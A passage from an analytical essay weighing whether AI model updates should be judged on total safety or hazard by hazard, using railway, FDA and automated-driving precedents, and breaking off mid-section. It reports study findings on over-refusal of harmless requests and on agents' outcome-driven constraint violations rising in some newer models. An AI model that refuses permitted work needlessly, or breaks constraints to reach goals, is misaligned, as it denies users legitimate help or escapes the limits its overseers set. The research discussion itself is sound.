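# Offsetting one hazard against another in "no worse than the previous model" safety claims

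## What "no worse than the previous model" can mean

Developers of large AI models often justify releasing a new version by claiming that it is no less safe than the one it replaces. This claim is ambiguous because a model can do harm in many unrelated ways, and an update can make some harms rarer and others more frequent. A new version may write fewer harassing messages but give more help to somebody who wants to build a weapon. Whether that version counts as "no worse" depends on whether the claim is about total harm or about each kind of harm separately, so a developer could release a model under one reading and have to hold it back under the other, given the same test results.

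### Hazards, safety cases and the comparison with a predecessor

A hazard category is a named class of harmful behaviour or outcome that a developer assesses separately, such as self-harm advice or help with weapons. Railway engineers, who have used comparative safety rules for decades, distinguish "hazard" from "risk". STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state service that oversees tramway and metro safety, takes both definitions from the European standard EN 50126. A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, and risk combines the expected frequency of a loss with its expected severity.

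Most tests of AI models measure only how often a model behaves unsafely, not how severe the harm is. A tester sends the model a set of prompts from one category and counts the unsafe replies. The result is a failure rate, the share of prompts that get an unsafe reply. A model that gives six unsafe replies per thousand prompts has the same failure rate whether those replies are insults or weapons instructions, though hardly anyone would call the two risks equal.

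Developers can bring such results together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and decision-makers then use it to decide whether to release the system. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing. A safety case must also establish an outcome, so showing that the developer ran the customary tests is not enough.

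A safety objective can be absolute. For example, in a sketch of a safety case for a current model, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. No set of test prompts measures a probability that small, so a developer needs a long chain of indirect argument to show that its system meets such an objective. A comparative safety claim sets an easier objective, which is that the system is at least as safe as a named reference system. When a developer updates a model, the natural reference is its predecessor.

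Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and give several reasons why AI developers end up arguing for safety by comparison. Developers don't fully specify a large model's behaviour in advance, so they find out what it can do after training it. There is often no fixed correct answer to test against, and the people or programs that did the job before were never formally certified. Models also keep changing, and every change makes the earlier evidence partly out of date. Where a developer cannot quantify absolute safety, Lee and colleagues recommend a "marginal safety claim", such as that a system is "at least as safe as the previous deployed version" on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

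Comparing a model with its predecessor also has a technical advantage. If the test prompts are too easy or the grading is too lenient, the measured failure rates of both versions will be too low, but part of that error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. EU regulators also allow some use of the method in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

A "no worse than the previous model" claim supports the new model's safety only to the extent that the previous model was shown to be safe. In an illustrative scenario from Lee and colleagues, two earlier versions of a language model have run in production for over a year without trouble, the new version matches or beats them on safety benchmarks, and the developer infers that it is safe. That inference is only as good as the benchmarks and the year of trouble-free use. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims in the literature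 often rely on a baseline without stating how well its own safety had been established. French practice for trams and metros is stricter. STRMTG accepts an existing system as a reference only after at least two years of operation with a favourable record, and its guide adds that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new one.

### The two rules

Suppose that a developer tests a model in several hazard categories, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some notation:

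- rᵢ is the risk from the predecessor in category i.
- r′ᵢ is the risk from the new version in the same category.
- wᵢ is the weight of category i, a positive number that sets how much the category counts in the total.

Global equivalence is the rule that the new version is acceptable if its total risk, over all hazards, is no higher than the predecessor's:

Σ wᵢ r′ᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Per-hazard non-regression is the rule that the new version is acceptable only if its risk is no higher in any hazard category:

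r′ᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every i

The first rule allows offsetting, which means a developer may let a gain in one category make up for a loss in another. The second rule doesn't allow this and doesn't use the weights.

The meaning of the weights depends on what rᵢ measures. If rᵢ is a bare failure rate, the weight has to account for everything the rate leaves out, mainly how much harm a typical failure does and how often real users make requests of that kind. Railway risk assessment has the same structure. Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter (2016), in *A possible universal approach for risk assessments*, describe the method of the signalling department at Swiss Federal Railways, which calculates the collective risk of a hazard as its frequency multiplied by its severity. With severity as the weight, the sum in the first rule is an estimate of total expected harm. Only the ratios between weights matter, since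 multiplying all the weights by the same number scales both sides of the inequality equally. Dividing each side by the sum of the weights gives a weighted mean, which is one common form of aggregate safety score (a single number that combines the results of several categories).

Per-hazard non-regression implies global equivalence. If r′ᵢ ≤ rᵢ holds in every category, then multiplying each inequality by its positive weight leaves its direction unchanged, and adding them all up gives the first rule. The reverse does not hold, because a sum can fall while one of its terms rises. An invented example, with failures per 1,000 test prompts in each category, shows how:

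| Hazard category | Predecessor | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Self-harm advice | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Privacy | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Help with weapons | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Unweighted mean | 23 | 15.25 | −7.75 |

With equal weights, the new version easily passes global equivalence because the mean failure rate drops by about a third. It fails per-hazard non-regression because help with weapons has tripled. The failure rates for the other three hazards fell by a combined 35 per thousand, so help with weapons could have risen from 2 per thousand to 37 before the unweighted mean returned to its old value of 23.

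Few people would defend the choice of equal weights for these four categories, and the first rule gives the opposite result once help with weapons weighs more than 8.75 times as much as each of the others. A new version satisfies per-hazard non-regression exactly when it satisfies global equivalence for every possible set of positive weights. The proof just given covers one direction. For the other, suppose that a single category got worse. Putting nearly all the weight on that category makes the total rise. Two people can therefore both accept a result that passes the per-hazard rule, however much they disagree about how bad harassment is compared with weapons help, but someone who rejects the weights behind a result that passes only the global rule has no reason to accept it.

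It also follows that any model that passes the per-hazard rule passes the global one. The rules therefore disagree only when the total falls or stays level while at least one category rises, as in the table.

Per-hazard non-regression still allows offsetting within each category, however, so the result depends on how the developer defines the categories. A developer who merged harassment and weapons into one category called "harmful requests", with the same number of prompts from each, would see failures fall from 42 to 26 and would report no regression (a worse result than the predecessor's on the same measure). A developer who split weapons into chemical, biological and conventional would make three comparisons instead of one, and might find a loss that the combined figure had hidden. With a single category the two rules are the same, and the finer the categories, the more their results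 can differ.

### Where the word "globally" comes from

The "global" in global equivalence comes from French railway safety, where it means "overall". The principle is known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") or GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent"). Boucault (2018), in *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems*, cites the formulation in the 2000 edition of EN 50126, that the risk of any new guided transport system must be "globally at least as good" as that of an equivalent existing one. For trams and metros, Article 3 of a 2017 French decree, which an STRMTG guide prints in full, requires that the "niveau global de sécurité" ("overall level of safety") for passengers, staff and third parties be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. The decree therefore sets one standard for the whole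 system and none for each type of accident, although STRMTG does not let gains on accidents to individuals make up for shortfalls on collective ones such as derailments. The same guide describes equivalence as an aim of "non-régression", so that word alone does not show which rule a writer has in mind. The current standard, CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), includes the principle only in an informative annex, beside ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality", which limits the risk to any one individual). At the European level, Bianco and colleagues place GAMAB within the common safety method of 2009, where comparison with a reference system is one of three routes open to a railway that makes a significant change. The principle has since been extended to automated road transport, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025)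 explains how to demonstrate it there.

### The same ambiguity in safety cases for AI

The French decree at least includes the word "global", but the usual phrasing in the literature on AI safety cases leaves both readings open. The review by Lee and colleagues is a good example because it is meant to give developers standard forms they can reuse. In its classification, a comparative argument establishes that a system is "no worse than a comparator across defined safety dimensions". "Across" can mean on each dimension or over all of them together. The accompanying example does not settle which is meant, because it concerns only one dimension, a misclassification rate no higher than that of a human baseline, and the two rules coincide when there is only one dimension.

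The choice becomes sharper in Lee and colleagues' marginal-risk pattern, a ready-made outline for cases without a fixed truth to test against. Developers who follow it measure how consistent the system's answers are when a request is reworded, how well it performs on safety-relevant tasks, and how it holds up in adversarial or cooperative "games" with people or other AI systems. Each of these three families of measurements has its own sub-claim. For consistency, the system should score at least as high as the comparator. In the games, it should do harm no more often than the comparator and recover better. For task performance, it only has to stay within accepted operational limits, regardless of how the comparator performs. So far, the outline resembles the per-hazard rule, applied to kinds of measurement instead of kinds of harm.

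The next step, however, merges the three families into a "composite marginal-risk index". The developer then shows, at a stated level of statistical confidence, that the index has not worsened by more than a margin δ, the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse". Because the index is a total, testing it is a version of global equivalence. Lee and colleagues do not say whether the overall claim holds if a sub-claim fails but the index passes. If every sub-claim has to hold, the index adds little beyond a summary. If passing the index is enough, a developer can offset a loss in one family with gains in the others. The four hazards in the table, averaged with equal weights, would pass even with a margin of zero. The pattern's evidence package does include the aggregation scripts, so a careful reviewer could separate the index into its components.

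Lee and colleagues define marginal risk as the difference in risk between the new arrangement and the old, where risk is a vector with nine components, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. The difference is therefore also a vector, and its nine entries may have different signs. In their worked case, however, they report a single number. The case concerns a government tender process in which two people used to score each bid and an AI model replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and the pairing of a person with the AI model in 2.8%, which gives a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. The evaluators also measured fairness deviation and the quality of the justifications, but the stated marginal risk includes neither. The case is an illustration, not a release decision, so it would be unfair to expect too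 much of it. But it is used to support the claim that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old, and the number concerns only reliability.

Another outline, the continuous-evolution pattern, is specifically for model updates. In it, the developer argues that the new version shows no statistically significant degradation against the prior one "on safety benchmarks". The pattern does not specify whether a worse result on one benchmark defeats the claim. If the developer in the invented example reported three improvements and one regression, a reviewer would not know from this wording whether to approve the release. Lee and colleagues come closer to a remedy in a further pattern, for systems that must meet several numerical thresholds at once. They ask the developer to declare in advance how the results will be combined, and to justify which threshold takes priority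 when two conflict. Applied to comparative claims, this requirement would make a developer choose between the two rules before the test results are in.

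## The case for judging the total

The case for global equivalence starts from the view that safety work exists to reduce harm. If a new version harms fewer people than its predecessor, a developer who keeps the predecessor in service because the new version is worse in one category has chosen the option that harms more people.

### Expected harm

The invented example in the previous section counted failures per 1,000 test prompts. To estimate the harm those failures would cause, suppose that the model has 10 million users, whose monthly request counts are shown below. Suppose also that one unsafe reply in 1,000 seriously harms someone in the harassment category, and one in 100 does in the self-harm and privacy categories. For weapons, suppose that one unsafe reply in 1,000 leads to an attack, and that each attack seriously harms 100 people.

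| Hazard category | Requests per month | Unsafe replies, predecessor | Unsafe replies, new version | People harmed, predecessor | People harmed, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 500,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Self-harm advice | 200,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Privacy | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 15 |
| Help with weapons | 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 801,000 | 28,002 | 15,506 | 100.2 | 65.6 |

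The new version spares 35 people a month in the first three categories. It also raises the expected number of weapons victims by 0.4 a month, since an attack is now expected about every 14 years instead of every 42. Per-hazard non-regression rejects the new version because of that increase, while global equivalence accepts it because the total number of expected victims falls. For someone who doesn't know which of these harms might reach them, the new version is about a third less dangerous. However, the people who gain may not be the people who lose, which is very important to the opposing case.

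The table also shows why a defender of the total distrusts a veto based on how frightening a category sounds. One more failure per thousand prompts harms 2 people a month in the self-harm category, 1 in privacy, 0.5 in harassment and 0.1 in weapons. These figures are the weights wᵢ from the first rule. Weapons has the smallest weight because so few users ask for that kind of help, even though an attack is by far the worst single event in the example.

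A critic will reply that developers can count requests but can only guess how likely an unsafe reply about weapons is to lead to an attack, and how many people the attack would harm. A defender can answer that the decision depends on these numbers even if nobody writes them down. The new version adds 0.004 attacks a month and spares 35 people elsewhere, so blocking it reduces expected harm only if an average attack harms more than 35 ÷ 0.004 = 8,750 people. Someone who blocks the release may well believe that, or may think it too likely to ignore, but writing the figure down lets other people dispute it. This answer seems right, though it moves the dispute to the size of an average attack, the quantity for which there is the least evidence.

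The argument also gives no reason to presume that a newer model lowers the total. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios, with results graded by a panel of four judges. The measured rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Anyone who defends global equivalence has to accept that it would also stop some releases.

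### The cost of waiting

A developer that fails the per-hazard rule keeps the old model in service while it works on a fix. In the example, each month of waiting leaves 35 more people harmed by harassment, self-harm advice and privacy failures, and spares an expected 0.4 from weapons. A three-month hold therefore results in a net increase of about 104 people harmed. They are easy to overlook, because the old model was already harming people at that rate and nobody will blame the release decision for the harm.

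The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed to draw up guidelines, made a similar point about self-driving vehicles. It wrote in its sixth rule that introducing such systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if they can reduce damage. In the same rule, the Commission called a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable, but it still recognised that withholding a safer system can be a moral failure.

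The veto also depends on which model is already in service. Suppose the new version in the example were in service and the developer proposed going back to the old one. Harassment, self-harm and privacy would all get worse, so per-hazard non-regression would forbid the return as well. In practice the rule favours whichever model is already running, without ranking the two. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) offers a parallel outside safety, comparing successive models as judges of search results. When a newer version was a real improvement, going back to its predecessor could lose more correct judgements than the upgrade had lost.

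One reason to favour the previous model is that users have already found many of its faults, whereas the new model's results come only from tests. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for the new model's gains, but not to ignore gains that are well established.

A more serious reply is that the veto makes developers fix regressions. If a company may release the new version with its weapons regression, it may never fix it. In the example, suppose the repair takes d months and the model stays in service for T months in total. Holding the release until the repair is done harms 35d people, while releasing at once and never repairing harms 0.4T. Holding is better only if 35d < 0.4T, which for a year of service means a repair within about four days. If an attack harmed 1,000 people instead of 100, the limit would be about six weeks.

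The comparison also assumes that a developer that releases the model at once won't repair it afterwards, though it could. But a developer may have quicker remedies than retraining, such as a separate filter that blocks weapons requests before they reach the model. If such a filter works and takes a day to install, the veto delays the release by only a day, and the argument from delay is weak. The argument is strongest when fixing the regression requires retraining and the gains elsewhere are large.

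### Training moves many behaviours at once

Developers cannot usually adjust one behaviour without affecting others, because training changes parameters that the model uses for everything. Suppose an update has a 90% chance of not making any given hazard category worse. If ten categories move independently, the chance that none gets worse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty categories, it is about 12%. If all the categories moved together, it would stay at 90%. A rule that no category may get worse is therefore harder to meet when the categories are less closely linked.

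Recent comparisons show that safety often changes unevenly between successive models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight model releases in two phases and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Between the older and newer GPT models, the rate rose by 18% on prompts that combined text with images and fell by 4% on text alone. These opposite changes were across kinds of input, not kinds of harm. The overall rate rose by 8%, so the update would have failed under either rule on this measure.

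Other work breaks the results down by type of failure. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find successful attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Cybercrime was the most common weakness in the first three generations and nearly disappeared in the fourth. Misinformation stayed high, at 52.8%, even though the fourth generation had the lowest overall attack success rate. The paper describes its ranking of the generations as directional, since it is based on only three independent searches per model. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the security of code written by successive models and found regressions in individual types of software weakness. On one type, the DeepSeek and Moonshot families moved in opposite directions. The study does not establish why security was lost, so it does not show that any gain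 caused a loss.

Researchers have measured one particular trade-off many times, the one between harmful compliance and needless refusal. A model that refuses more requests will probably refuse more of the dangerous ones, but also more of the harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on four sets of prompts. They defined the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate as the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe reply. Some of their results on one of the four sets, OR-Bench, were:

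| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation between the two failure rates (−0.032). The first two models look like opposite ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both. A developer who accepts more of one failure therefore won't necessarily get less of the other, and a well-trained model can have little of either.

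However, comparisons between unrelated models may be a poor guide to the effects of an update, which takes place within one model family. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), researchers tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. They too found no significant correlation overall, but within families whose models rarely broke safety rules, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, compared with a mean of 11.9% across all models. Al Hasan and Biswas saw a mild version of this pattern in Llama, where over-refusal rose from 6.62% to 8.61% over successive generations while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. In Qwen, by contrast, harmful compliance fell slightly and over-refusal stayed low.

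This evidence supports global equivalence less strongly than it first appears to. Needless refusal usually makes a model less useful, not more hazardous. A new version that became safer in every hazard category by refusing more would pass both rules, though its users would find it more annoying. This trade-off makes the two rules give different results only where refusal itself does harm, as it might when a robot declines to fetch a patient's medicine. The results on kinds of attack and kinds of weakness are more relevant but more limited.

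There is some direct evidence that different hazards improve together. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests a way to keep a model safe while training it on new tasks. The method uses a safety gradient, the direction in which training on safety examples would push the model's parameters. A gradient taken from examples of one kind of harm protected well against that kind but not always against others. When the gradient came from one general safety example, attacks rarely succeeded in any category tested, including malware, fraud and privacy violations. That single example worked almost as well as an average over 64 varied ones. The researchers conclude that the main safety-relevant directions are largely shared. If so, a developer may be able to improve many categories at once.

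Shared directions explain only part of how a model represents harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a model's internal representation of harm into a general part and a remainder specific to each category. Altering the remainder alone changed what the model treated as harmful and what it refused. It also tended to strengthen the general signal in later layers of the network, so the two parts are not independent. Together, these results suggest that categories are related closely enough for a model to improve on all of them at once, but that a developer with many categories should expect an occasional loss because the connection is only partial. The developer can keep retraining until no category is worse, but this causes the delay already described.

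### Net judgements in other fields

Defenders of global equivalence can also point out that regulators accept net judgements about machines that kill people. The French tramway rule in the previous section is one precedent. Two others, from road traffic and medicine, each come with conditions.

The German Ethics Commission's second rule treats automated driving as justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the Commission calls a positive balance of risks. The third rule adds that technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing the technology if the balance is fundamentally positive. A car that prevented many collisions caused by tired drivers could thus be licensed even if its sensors sometimes caused a collision that a human driver would have avoided. This standard is stricter than global equivalence in one respect,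 because it requires total harm to fall rather than stay the same. It also compares the car with a human driver rather than with an earlier version of the software.

The same report appears to forbid offsetting. Its ninth rule prohibits any attempt "to offset victims against one another" in an unavoidable accident, and says that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. An opponent of global equivalence could quote this rule as readily as a defender could quote the second rule.

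The Commission reconciles the two by looking at when the choice is made. A car that picks a particular pedestrian to hit in order to save two others is sacrificing that person, whereas a manufacturer who programs every car to minimise injuries doesn't yet know who will be hurt. A member of the Commission, interviewed in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, drew the same contrast with a hijacked airliner, whose passengers the authorities can identify before they decide to shoot it down. An AI developer choosing between two versions is in the manufacturer's position, because the victims of either version are still unknown.

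The report, however, defends general programming to reduce casualties only if it lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The Commission compares such programming to vaccination, which is in everybody's interest beforehand even though it will injure a few. So the report supports net judgement across types of accident, provided that each person's overall risk falls. A model update that made most users safer and one group less safe would not meet that condition, even if it reduced total harm.

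The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that looks even more like a "no worse than the previous model" claim. A manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already sold, called the predicate. Where the technology differs, the new device must be "as safe and effective" as the predicate. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018), a non-binding guidance document, explains how its reviewers make that comparison. The two devices need not have identical profiles of benefit and risk, and reviewers may consider each type of harm both individually and in aggregate. The guidance distinguishes four outcomes:

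| | Risk rises | Risk falls or stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit rises or stays level | Weigh benefit against risk | Generally equivalent |
| Benefit falls | Generally not equivalent | Weigh benefit against risk |

One hypothetical case in the FDA's guidance comes close to offsetting one hazard against another. A manufacturer redesigns a powered rongeur, an instrument for cutting bone in spinal surgery. The new one cuts more deeply, which raises the risk of injury to nerve roots, blood vessels and the membrane around the spinal cord. It also shortens the operation, reducing time under anaesthesia and exposure to infection, and its shape makes damage to neighbouring tissue less likely in places that are hard to reach. Animal tests show that the added injuries are rare, and the label includes instructions for choosing the right size. The FDA would probably find the device equivalent. Its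 reviewers record the shorter anaesthesia and lower infection risk as benefits, but these are reductions in other hazards, so in substance they offset the higher risk of nerve injury.

The FDA is less permissive than this case suggests. It generally expects to find a device not equivalent to its predicate if risk rises or benefit falls, and it weighs risks and benefits to decide exceptions. A device fails before any weighing if its new technology raises questions of safety and effectiveness that the predicate did not. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could offset a small rise in a familiar harm but not a new kind of danger. Most of the examples in the FDA's guidance weigh risk against medical benefit. In one, a portable infusion pump drifts out of calibration more readily than the hospital version but can be used in an ambulance. The corresponding argument for an AI model would be that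 it is more useful, but that doesn't support a claim that it is no less safe.

Comparison with a predicate has also failed badly. In its report on the 2014 draft of the guidance, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) recalled the metal-on-metal hip implants that reached patients through such comparisons, with disastrous effects, after reviewers failed to appreciate how the newer versions differed. The mistake was relying on an older device's record without enough new evidence. A per-hazard rule applied to the same evidence would have led to the same mistake, so the case is a warning about comparative claims in general more than about offsetting.

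British railway guidance gives more mixed support to the case for judging the total. Under the European common safety method, a company can estimate the risks of a change directly instead of comparing the changed system with a reference system. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018) allows companies that do so to judge the risks "either individually or collectively", depending on the acceptance criteria. It is stricter about using a reference system, the route that most resembles a comparison with the previous model. Companies that take this route have to work out which hazards the reference system covers, and where the new system departs from it they must show the same performance or add further safety measures.

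### What the position must assume

Global equivalence delivers less harm only if the developer can put all the hazards on a common scale. The table did this by counting each seriously harmed person as one, whether the harm was a leaked medical record or a death. Other weights give different totals, and choosing them is a separate problem. Even the raw counts may be unstable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same replies, and the graders' results were very similar for needless refusal but varied substantially for harmful compliance. Lee and colleagues caution that such statistical arguments, including those that aggregate risks across metrics, are sensitive to how the metrics are designed and to assumptions of independence.

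The developer must also know the exposure, or how often people make each kind of request. In the example, the added weapons harm would cancel the entire gain if people made 87,500 weapons requests a month instead of 1,000. Before release, a developer can count only the requests that its existing models receive. That count could be too low for weapons requests, because people who want help with weapons have a reason to move to whichever model gives it.

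Finally, no category can have a catastrophic tail, meaning a small chance of harm so large that it dominates the average. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 harm one person and the hundredth harms a million. The average is then about 10,000 victims per attack, which is above the threshold of 8,750, so the new version is more harmful than the old one. Yet a developer who had seen only ordinary attacks would estimate the average at one and confidently release the new version. At one attack every 14 years, an attack that harms a million people would happen about once in 1,400 years, too rarely for the developer to correct the estimate from experience.

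Regulators who accept net judgements tend to deal with catastrophic events separately. The Office of Rail and Road describes design targets for electronic systems under which a failure that could directly kill many people should occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the one for a failure that would typically affect very few people. The German Ethics Commission accepted a positive balance of risks, but added in its fourteenth rule that automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks on the vehicles' systems would not "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport".

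## The case for judging each hazard separately

In the invented example, the new version spares 35 people a month from harassment, self-harm and privacy failures, and adds an expected 0.4 victims of attacks. Defenders of per-hazard non-regression can accept both figures and still object to subtracting the second from the first, because the two may count different people and different kinds of loss.

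### Who gains and who loses

Economists use two tests for a change that helps some people and hurts others. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few real policies meet this test, so in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker one. A change passes if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer, but the government could have taxed the people who gained to compensate the landlords.

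Global equivalence resembles the Kaldor–Hicks test, with harm in place of money. A new version passes if the gains at least equal the losses, regardless of who receives either. Per-hazard non-regression is closer to the Pareto test. Let a person's total risk be Σ aᵢ rᵢ, where aᵢ is that person's exposure to hazard i and rᵢ is the risk per unit of exposure. Each person's exposures serve as weights, so by the earlier proof a new version passes the per-hazard rule exactly when nobody's total risk can rise, whatever their exposures.

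Suppose the model runs in a country of 50 million people, 10 million of whom use it, and that harassment, self-harm and privacy failures harm only users, while an attack can harm anyone. A user's yearly risk from the first three hazards falls from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 12,800. Everyone's yearly risk of harm in an attack rises from about 1 in 21 million to 1 in 7 million. For users, the reduction far outweighs the increase, but the other 40 million people get only the extra risk. Users don't pay them for bearing it, and no payment could compensate someone who dies.

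The extra risk is small, about one in ten million a year for each non-user, and people who favor judging updates by total risk will say that it doesn't justify leaving users in more danger. The example also assumes that non-users gain nothing from the update. If the model's harassing messages and privacy leaks often hurt non-users as well, the update could lower everybody's total risk and still fail the per-hazard rule. The German Ethics Commission requires no more than this when it says that safety programming should reduce the risk to every road user, so per-hazard non-regression is stricter than fairness between people requires.

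The rule is too lax in another respect. A model could become safer for adults who ask about self-harm but more dangerous for teenagers who do, and the self-harm category as a whole could still improve. The rule protects a group only if the developer measures that group's risk separately.

### Koopman's criticism of the net balance

The same dispute has gone further over automated vehicles, where the German car industry in particular has adopted the positive risk balance as its standard. The best-developed criticism of that standard comes from Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the legal scholar William Widen. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they argue that a fleet can reduce total harm while shifting risk onto people who are already vulnerable, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children, road workers and people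 with disabilities. They quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Such a vehicle may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. In their own example, total deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

Koopman and Widen treat the net balance as necessary but insufficient, and add several other conditions, including a ban on shifting net risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which they cite, goes further and says that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman recommends making a vehicle acceptable on several constraints before optimising its safety or profitability.

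The usual reply, which Koopman and Widen attribute to a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, is that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. A manufacturer should deploy the technology as soon as it reduces overall harm, because more people die with each year of delay. In the example, protecting 100 pedestrians means letting 1,000 car occupants die. One could add that most pedestrians also travel by car, so the new vehicle would make most of them safer over a year of ordinary travel. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer arguably limits how much safety the technology can deliver.

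This reply is strong when the same people bear both risks, but weak when the added risk falls on a separate group that gets little from the change, such as people who walk everywhere because they cannot afford a car. Much of Koopman and Widen's argument is a forecast, supported mainly by hypothetical cases, that the public will reject vehicles that shift risk in this way. The forecast could be wrong without weakening the moral complaint that a pedestrian has no reason to accept a higher risk for the benefit of drivers. For AI models, the closest parallel is harm to people who never chose to use the model.

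### Harms that are catastrophic or cannot be undone

A developer can apologise for a harassing message and fix the fault that caused it, but it cannot bring back people killed in an attack. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers, treats this difference as relevant to which risks deserve special attention. It lists several characteristics that help make a risk "systemic", which roughly means large enough to affect society as a whole. Such a risk may be difficult or impossible to reverse, set off chain reactions, develop faster than anyone can respond, or let a few people do disproportionate damage.

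These characteristics are a problem for offsetting because a total gives every harm a finite weight. Suppose a developer counts an attack with a million victims as a million times worse than one serious privacy leak. An update that adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an attack then leaves the total unchanged if it also prevents 1,000 leaks a year. Someone who finds that exchange absurd may think that no number of prevented leaks could make up for the attack, rather than that the attack should have a larger weight.

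Per-hazard non-regression only forbids an update from raising the risk from any hazard above the previous model's level. Defenders of judging models by total risk can object that people accept small chances of death for small benefits every day, for instance by driving to a restaurant, and that nobody could live by a rule that forbids this. That objection works against a stricter rule, which would eliminate catastrophic risk no matter what benefits were lost. Accepting a small risk for oneself is also different from imposing it on a million other people.

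Developers can also measure frequent harms much sooner than rare ones, which is another reason to keep such harms out of the total. Koopman and Widen put the US rate of road deaths at about one per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each. Human drivers would have caused about 0.04 deaths over three million miles, so a company with no deaths had learned almost nothing about how its cars' death rate compared with that of human drivers. Any early claim of a net benefit has to rest on minor crashes and a guess about how they relate to fatal ones. An AI developer who adds harassment and help with weapons into one total has a similar problem. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) asks whether safety is just the smallest possible sum of risks, and puts question marks in place of the product of a near-zero probability and a catastrophe.

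The errors may also occur together. When every car uses the same computer driver, a whole fleet can learn at once, but Koopman and Widen warn that one defective software update could then cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. All users of a language model likewise get the same version, so a weakness that one attacker finds is available to every other attacker on the same day. Forecasts that treat failures as independent will underestimate how bad the worst month could be.

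But irreversibility alone does not decide the example, because bad self-harm advice also kills people, and the new version harms 20 fewer people a month in that category. If the developer refuses the trade, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and their deaths are as irreversible as deaths in an attack. The case against offsetting weapons help therefore has to rest on the possible size of an attack and on how little anyone knows about its probability. That is a good reason to treat a few catastrophic hazards separately, but not to forbid a developer from trading a little more harassment for much better privacy.

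### What a regression does to a safety case

A developer can build a safety case as a tree. The claim that the system is safe enough stands at the top, each hazard has its own claim below it, and each of those claims rests on its own evidence. For weapons, the branch might run as follows:

1. The predecessor's weapons risk was acceptable.
2. The new version helps with weapons no more often than the predecessor did.
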